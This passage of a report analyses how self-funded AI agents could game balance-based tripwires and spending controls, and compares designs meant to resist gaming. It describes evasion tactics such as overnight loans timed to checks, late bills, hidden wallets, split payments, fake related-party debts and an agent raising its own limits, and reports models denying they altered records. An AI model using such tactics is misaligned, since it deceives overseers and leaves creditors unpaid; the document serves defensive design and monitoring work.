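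People also risk punishment, as when Tether paid a $41 million penalty. Khokhar and colleagues found that the year-end rise in cash became smaller after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made US executives personally responsible for their companies' accounts. They warn that other changes around that time could explain this. An agent faces no such penalty, and its owner may not know what it is doing.

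A lender sees a company's accounts every few months, but an agent's overseer can follow a wallet on a public blockchain minute by minute. Anyone could see the $100 arrive at 11 p.m. and leave at 1 a.m. Khokhar and colleagues found a smaller year-end rise at companies that outsiders monitored more closely. However, a blockchain records payments but not unpaid bills, so late payment would be harder to spot than a loan.

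An overseer that controls the software that signs an agent's payments can also make a forbidden payment impossible. A lender, by contrast, can forbid a company to borrow elsewhere but can only enforce the contract after the company has broken it. The overseer loses this advantage if the agent controls its own keys or has a wallet that the overseer doesn't know about.

### Gaming or ordinary business?

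Most of these patterns can also come from an agent that is just trying to make money. Competent treasurers collect early and pay late. According to CFO, of the 609 surveyed companies that improved their working capital in the last quarter of 2006, 80% saw it worsen in the next quarter. Some were seasonal businesses such as retailers, and others may have had one unusually good quarter and then returned to normal.

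A balance that is high only at midnight misleads an overseer whether or not the agent intends it to. Intent matters more for predicting how the agent will respond if the check moves to noon. An agent that pays late by habit will probably keep doing so, but one that is gaming the check will adjust to the new time.

Asking the agent isn't a reliable way to find out whether it has gamed the threshold. *Survive at All Costs* asked four models that had changed the company's records whether they had done so, and three denied it, even when shown the evidence.

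An overseer can learn more by running copies of the same agent with the floor at $1,000, at $1,500 and with no floor. Nobody can rerun a company's year with a different covenant in this way. Always collecting invoices in the evening is ordinary business, but if the agent does so only when its balance is near whichever floor applies, the floor is the cause. Even then, the agent may have learned the habit from past rewards without planning to mislead anyone.

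### Which predictions have the most support?

The ranking below is a judgment of how strongly the evidence suggests that a threshold would *cause* each behaviour in an agent that loses something when restricted. Behaviours that large studies have found in companies or banks rank highest, followed by those known from single cases, then those supported only by reasoning.

| Rank | Prediction | Support | What would refute it |
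|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents time receipts and payments around the check | Strong | Moving the check to another hour leaves the timing of payments unchanged |
| 2 | Agents near a floor delay their bills | Fairly strong, if they can get credit | Suppliers' records show that they pay no later than they do without a floor |
| 3 | Agents move value into or out of what the rule counts | Fairly strong, especially for ceilings | Transfers between an agent's accounts are no more common near the threshold |
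| 4 | Agents borrow briefly or get help from related parties | Moderate for related parties, weak for strangers | Short-lived inflows are no more common before a check when the agent is just below the floor |
| 5 | Agents stay under a ceiling by buying copies or assets | Weak, though the pattern itself is likely | Raising the ceiling doesn't change the balance at which they buy |
| 6 | Agents take bad bets near a floor | Weak, with mixed evidence | The same agents bet just as riskily when the floor is removed |
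| 7 | Agents restart a grace period with a small payment | Very weak | Spells below the floor are no more likely to end on the last permitted day |

Bad bets rank low on the list because the average distressed bank became more cautious, but they could do the most damage, since an agent that loses one may have nothing left to pay its creditors. All the listed predictions about floors would be wrong if agents that knew about a floor had the same pattern of balances, debts and transfers as agents without one. The most likely explanation would be that restriction takes away nothing those agents are trying to keep.

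## Which designs are harder to game?

An agent can pass a midnight balance check by taking out an overnight loan. The wallets that companies now offer for agents mostly use other controls. They limit how much an agent may pay and to whom, and they can require a person to approve large payments.

### Controls already in use

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, lets the owner of an agent's wallet cap its transfers per payment, day, week and month. Circle's example sets these caps at $100, $500, $2,000 and $5,000. The owner can also approve or block particular recipients. The agent never sees the keys that sign its payments, and Circle screens each transfer against sanctions lists before it goes through. None of the spending policies Circle describes depends on the wallet's balance.

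To change a policy, the owner must enter a code that Circle emails to the address used for the agent's session. An agent that can read that mailbox might be able to raise its own limits.

Fireblocks, which stores digital assets for companies, also keeps the keys away from the agent. Customers can set a cap per payment, a cap per hour or day, a list of approved destinations, and an amount above which a person must approve. Fireblocks enforces these rules on its own systems, so they still hold if an attacker takes over the computer running the agent.

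The agent's software can also refuse a payment that the wallet can't cover. Operators can switch this check off, and Fireblocks warns that it is "not a spending limit". Fireblocks advises customers to keep little money in each wallet and top it up on a schedule, because an agent can't lose more than it holds. That suits an agent on an allowance, but a self-funded agent adds its earnings to its own wallet, so its owner would also have to move the surplus out regularly.

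Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes a system that does include a floor. It puts each payment through eight checks before signing it:

1. The size of the payment
2. The time of day
3. The recipient
4. The blockchain
5. The type of transaction
6. Whether the agent has paid anyone before
7. Whether the payment would leave at least a minimum balance
8. Total spending over the day, week and month

A payment that fails a check goes to a person for approval. The seventh check uses the balance after the payment, so it stops a payment that would take the balance below the floor. It doesn't stop the agent from running up unpaid bills.

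Wang's limits also apply to each currency separately, so an agent that may spend $500 a day in USDC and €500 a day in a euro stablecoin can spend both amounts each day. Wang acknowledges that the checks provide no protection if the agent can reach the signing software directly.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) criticizes the spending controls that the internet company Cloudflare has announced for agents, because they limit single payments but not sequences of payments. Circle and Fireblocks cap the total over a period, but a total doesn't show what the payments achieve together. Ten $50 payments to ten approved hosting companies would stay within Circle's example limits and could pay for ten copies of the agent.

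### Connecting the limit to the action

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a limit that might have saved it but hadn't connected the limit to its trading system. In July 2012 a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On August 1, old code on that server began sending orders without recording that other traders had already filled them.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

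The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. If the positions had grown at an even pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Passing the limit didn't stop new orders. Knight relied on staff to watch a monitor that showed the positions but not the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

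The US market access rule already required brokers to have stronger controls. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the whole firm. The broker must keep "direct and exclusive control" of these checks and review them every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

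For an AI agent, the equivalent is a check that the overseer controls, inside the software that signs payments. A dashboard that turns red when the balance falls below the floor would have the same weakness as Knight's monitor.

Brokers still make mistakes with automatic limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, lists firms that didn't make sure temporary limit increases ended, and firms that relied on several separate controls without considering the total. An overseer should therefore make any temporary exception for an agent expire automatically.

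### Ways to improve a balance tripwire

A connected tripwire still acts on whatever number it reads, and the agent may have inflated that number. The table compares eight changes to a simple floor or ceiling on cash:

| Change | Mainly blocks | Main cost | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the balance over 30 days | One-day loans | Reacts slowly to a sudden loss | Long loans, unpaid bills |
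| Check at random times | Loans timed around a check | Trips honest agents during brief dips | Loans held all day, unpaid bills |
| Subtract debts from cash | Loans and late payment | Needs records from suppliers and lenders | Hidden debts |
| Add up related wallets | Second wallets | Someone has to work out which wallets are related | Wallets nobody has linked |
| Restrict gradually | Much of the motive to fake or gamble | Acts weakly just below the line | Cheap loans |
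| Use two triggers, either of which is enough | Faking one figure | More false alarms | Faking both |
| Require a bond | Leaving victims unpaid | Ties up money | Harm larger than the bond |
| Start a human review | Needless restrictions | Staff time | Misleading the reviewer |

### Averages and random checks

A one-day loan of $5,000 raises that day's balance by $5,000 but a 30-day average by only about $167. To raise the average by the full $5,000, the agent would have to keep the loan for all 30 days, which would cost $150 instead of $5 if the lender charges $5 a day. Bank regulators proposed averages for the same reason.

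Averages react slowly to a sudden loss, as with the 90-day trigger proposed for contingent capital. A designer can avoid this by restricting the agent when either its current balance or its average balance is too low. A sudden loss then triggers the restriction through the current balance, and a brief loan doesn't raise the average enough to prevent it. The rule will also restrict a larger number of honest agents, and an agent that recovers will stay restricted until its average is high enough again.

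If checks come at random times, an agent that borrows to make its balance look healthier has to keep the loan all day to be sure of passing. If it borrows for two hours out of 24, a random check has only an 8% chance of falling within those hours. But if the overseer makes exactly one check a day and the agent can tell when it has happened, the agent knows it won't be checked again before midnight. Giving every hour a 1-in-24 chance of a check, even after one has already happened that day, removes that safe period.

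Under random checks, an honest agent whose balance dips below the floor for two hours every day has a more than 90% chance of triggering the tripwire at least once in a month. An overseer who can read a wallet continuously is better off using the average balance. Random checks make more sense for things that are expensive to examine, such as suppliers' unpaid invoices. Only the timing of the checks is secret, so creditors can still compare the overseer's decision with a published floor.

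### Debts and related wallets

Net worth already subtracts loans and unpaid bills, but it also counts money that customers owe the agent, which is easy to invent. For example, an agent could bill a related agent $500 for work that neither of them did.

Net worth can also be high when the agent can't pay its bills. Suppose an agent has $200 in cash, a customer who owes it $2,000, and a $700 bill due tomorrow. Its net worth is $1,500, but it is $500 short. Cash minus debts is a safer measure because it ignores what customers owe, but it will raise false alarms for financially sound agents whose customers pay slowly.

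Debts are hard to see on a blockchain. Fireblocks suggests comparing two records of each payment, one on the blockchain and one kept by the merchant's payment processor. Neither record shows bills the agent hasn't paid, so suppliers would have to report them.

Alternatively, the overseer could require the agent to pay in advance for everything it buys. Some agents already do this through x402, a standard under which a website quotes a price and the agent pays before it receives anything. An agent that used only x402 and couldn't borrow would have few debts to hide.

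Floors and ceilings need to treat related wallets differently. A ceiling should apply to their combined total, since otherwise the agent can move its surplus to another wallet. Wang uses a similar rule for spending, in which every payment by a sub-agent also comes out of its parent's budget, so a family of agents can't get around a limit by adding members.

A floor that adds up several agents' wallets can miss that one of them owes more than it has. Suppose agent A has $5,000 and no debts, while agent B has $100 and owes $2,000. Together they have $3,100 left after debts, but B's creditors can't collect from A unless A has guaranteed B's debts. A floor should therefore test each agent separately and ignore money that related agents have lent it. The agents should also keep their money in separate wallets, as Fireblocks advises, so that an attacker who takes over one agent can't spend the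 others' funds.

### Gradual restrictions

In the earlier model, a restriction that cost $500 led every agent less than $1,000 below the floor to fake enough balance to reach it. Now suppose the restriction instead costs the agent ten cents for every dollar it is below the floor, up to $500. An agent gains from faking another dollar only while doing so costs less than ten cents. With the same faking costs as before, it stops at $100. If there are ten agents per $100 of balance, about ten would reach the floor instead of 100, and the rest would look only $100 richer than they are.

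Gradual restriction also removes much of the reason to gamble. The earlier agent with $1,200 and a $300 bill preferred a losing bet if restriction would cost it more than about $233. Under the gradual rule, the safe job leaves it $50 below the floor, which costs it $5. The bet has a 70% chance of leaving it $300 below, which costs it $21 on average. The safe job also earns more on average, so it is now clearly better.

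A smooth slope works better than a few large steps. With four widely spaced steps that each cost $125, agents up to $500 below each step would fake their balances. About 200 agents would do so instead of 100, though each by a smaller amount.

All of this depends on each additional dollar costing more to fake than the last. If a lender charges a flat 1%, each borrowed dollar costs the agent one cent and saves it ten, so the agent borrows enough to reach the floor. Gradual restriction therefore works best with a measure that loans can't raise.

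### Two triggers

Suppose two independent signals each catch 80% of agents in trouble and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. How well they work together depends on whether the rule requires both:

| Rule | Agents in trouble caught | Sound agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80% | 5% |
| Both signals required | 64% | 0.25% |
| Either signal enough | 96% | 9.75% |

Requiring both signals to trip makes sense for contingent capital, where traders may want to force a conversion. But a self-funded agent usually has an incentive to avoid triggering the rule, and it can do that by faking just one signal. A reasonable compromise is to start a review when either signal trips and restrict the agent when both do.

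The signals also have to be independent in practice. An agent's balance and its runway both depend on the same wallet, so one loan improves both. Suppliers' reports of unpaid bills would be a better signal to pair with the balance.

### Money held by someone else

A bond is money that an agent or its owner deposits with a third party, who uses it to pay people the agent has harmed or failed to pay. The agent can't spend the deposit. It matters little whether the deposit is borrowed, as long as the lender can't take it back early, because the money is still there when a victim claims it. A bond therefore avoids a weakness in Shavell's case for minimum assets, which assumes that a court can find and take them.

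Bonds are expensive for small agents. If an agent could otherwise earn 10% a year on its money, a $2,000 bond costs it $200 a year. The bond also covers only the first $2,000 of harm, and it has to stay in place for some time after the agent stops working, since victims may not notice the harm right away.

The closest existing practice is escrow, in which a third party holds a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK* a system on Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, that keeps payments in escrow while another agent evaluates the work. They warn that an attacker could compromise the evaluator. Deciding whether an agent caused wider harm would be harder than deciding whether it delivered its work.

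### When a person should step in

As with loan covenants, a tripwire that only starts a review can have a tight threshold. But reviewers' time is expensive compared with what many agents spend. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) found a median payment of $0.007 in records from Gordon AI, which sells payment services for agents. They assume that one human review costs $1, or 143 times that amount. Even at ten cents a review, running their fraud detectors would cost more than the total value of the payments they protect.

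Srivastava and Paul conclude that a person should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than examine each payment. They estimate that reviewing payments becomes worthwhile once the median payment reaches about $0.05, so an agent that makes larger purchases could justify closer supervision.

Too many requests can also make reviews worthless. Wang worries that a person who gets 50 requests in half an hour, or one every 36 seconds, might start approving them without looking.

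A tripwire should usually pause the agent automatically, with any review coming afterward. At the rate Knight was losing money, a ten-minute meeting about whether to stop trading would have cost about $100 million. Brokers use both "hard" blocks, which reject an order, and "soft" blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA recommends that employees record their reasons and that a supervisor check them. An agent could similarly face a soft block when its balance falls to a set level and a hard block at a lower level.

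### What should a tripped agent still be able to do?

Freezing an agent's whole wallet stops it from paying people it already owes, and suppliers who fear a freeze could rush to collect. Wang's emergency freeze blocks these payments because the system signs nothing more for the agent. The freeze also can't recall payments the system has already signed.

A better restriction would let the agent pay existing bills, give refunds, and keep its server running long enough to finish or hand over its work. It would stop the agent from borrowing, copying itself, or sending money to new addresses. An overseer could do part of this today by limiting the wallet's payments to an approved list of existing suppliers.

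Agents could exploit these exceptions too. An agent that expected to set off its tripwire could invent a debt to a related wallet and "repay" it. The overseer should accept only bills that an unrelated supplier registered before the tripwire went off. If there isn't enough money to pay every supplier in full, they should share what is left in proportion to what the agent owes them. With $1,200 left and $2,000 in debts, each would get 60 cents on the dollar, so nobody would gain by claiming first.

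The cost of an orderly shutdown helps set the floor. Suppose a shutdown would take $400 for bills, $150 for refunds and $50 for a server. If the wallet checks the balance before every payment, a floor of $600 is enough. If it checks only once a day and the agent may spend $500 a day, the floor has to be $1,100, because the agent could spend the full $500 between checks. A tighter flow limit therefore allows a lower floor.

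The agent also has to be competent enough to close down properly. The Automaton's switch to a cheaper model would leave a weaker model to deal with creditors. Limiting what the agent can buy and setting aside enough money to run a capable model would be safer.

### Looking for gaming in the records

An overseer with the records of many agents can check whether they are gaming a floor. Suppose 1,000 agents face the same $1,000 floor, which a program checks at midnight. The overseer also records their balances at noon:

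| Balance | Agents at noon | Agents at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| $900–999 | 10 | 2 |
| $1,000–1,099 | 10 | 18 |

If each of these 20 agents were equally likely to be on either side of the floor, at least 18 would be on the safe side only about 1 time in 5,000. The evidence is weaker if all the agents run on the same model or depend on the same customers, because their balances may then move together for other reasons.

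The counts suggest that about eight agents raised their balances above the floor for the check, but they don't identify those agents. If the overseer punished all 18 agents just above the floor, about ten of them would have done nothing wrong. The test therefore supports changing how the tripwire measures balances, but it is weak grounds for restricting any particular agent.

To judge one agent, the overseer needs a pattern in that agent's own records, such as loans taken out before every check and repaid soon after.

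Checks on payment records can miss a lot of misconduct, though. Srivastava and Paul created artificial records based partly on 1,068 real payments and added 20 kinds of fraud and other misconduct. Gordon AI's detectors flagged 53% of cases in which an agent split payments to stay under a limit, and none in which an agent rotated among payees. They also flagged 6.5% of ordinary cases. With about 30 cases of each kind, the 53% figure could be off by 19 percentage points either way. Other detectors might do better.

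Reading an agent's written reasoning can help catch attempts to game a tripwire. Srivastava and Paul tested two tools on a sentence in which an agent planned to split a payment into three to stay under a limit. A widely used security scanner did not flag the sentence, because it looks for attempts to break a model's safety rules. A language model acting as a judge gave it a suspicion score of 0.95 out of 1. However, the judge also flagged 13% of honest cases, and this approach works only if agents write down their plans.

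### How US banks handle split payments

US banks face a similar problem with cash. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid the report. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to add up a business day's cash deposits if it knows they are by or for the same person. Two such deposits of $6,000 on Monday count as $12,000.

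One such deposit on Monday and another on Tuesday would not trigger a report. But the U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it illegal to split transactions to avoid a report. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Structure (structuring)* covers transactions of any amount, at any number of banks, over any number of days.

Banks also have to decide when to add up the deposits of related companies. *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, tells them to presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if one person owns them all. A bank can decide otherwise if, for example, the companies share staff and an address or regularly pay one another's expenses. If two companies linked in this way deposit $6,000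 and $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports $11,000. An overseer could look for similar links between agents, such as a shared server or a habit of paying each other's bills.

A ban on deliberately splitting payments would be hard to apply to an agent, because someone would have to establish why it split them. A rolling limit avoids that question by counting every payment in the last 24 hours. It also stops an agent from spending its full allowance at 11:59 p.m. and again two minutes later, which a limit that resets at midnight would allow. Circle's caps use rolling periods. But each wallet company sees only its own wallets, so an agent with accounts at two companies could still spend up to the limit at each.

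The cash rule also does little harm to honest customers who cross the threshold, because the bank files a report and lets the deposit go ahead. Treasury is now considering higher reporting thresholds that also account for how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Overseers could similarly loosen an agent's limits as it builds a good record, although an agent might behave well for months just to get them loosened.
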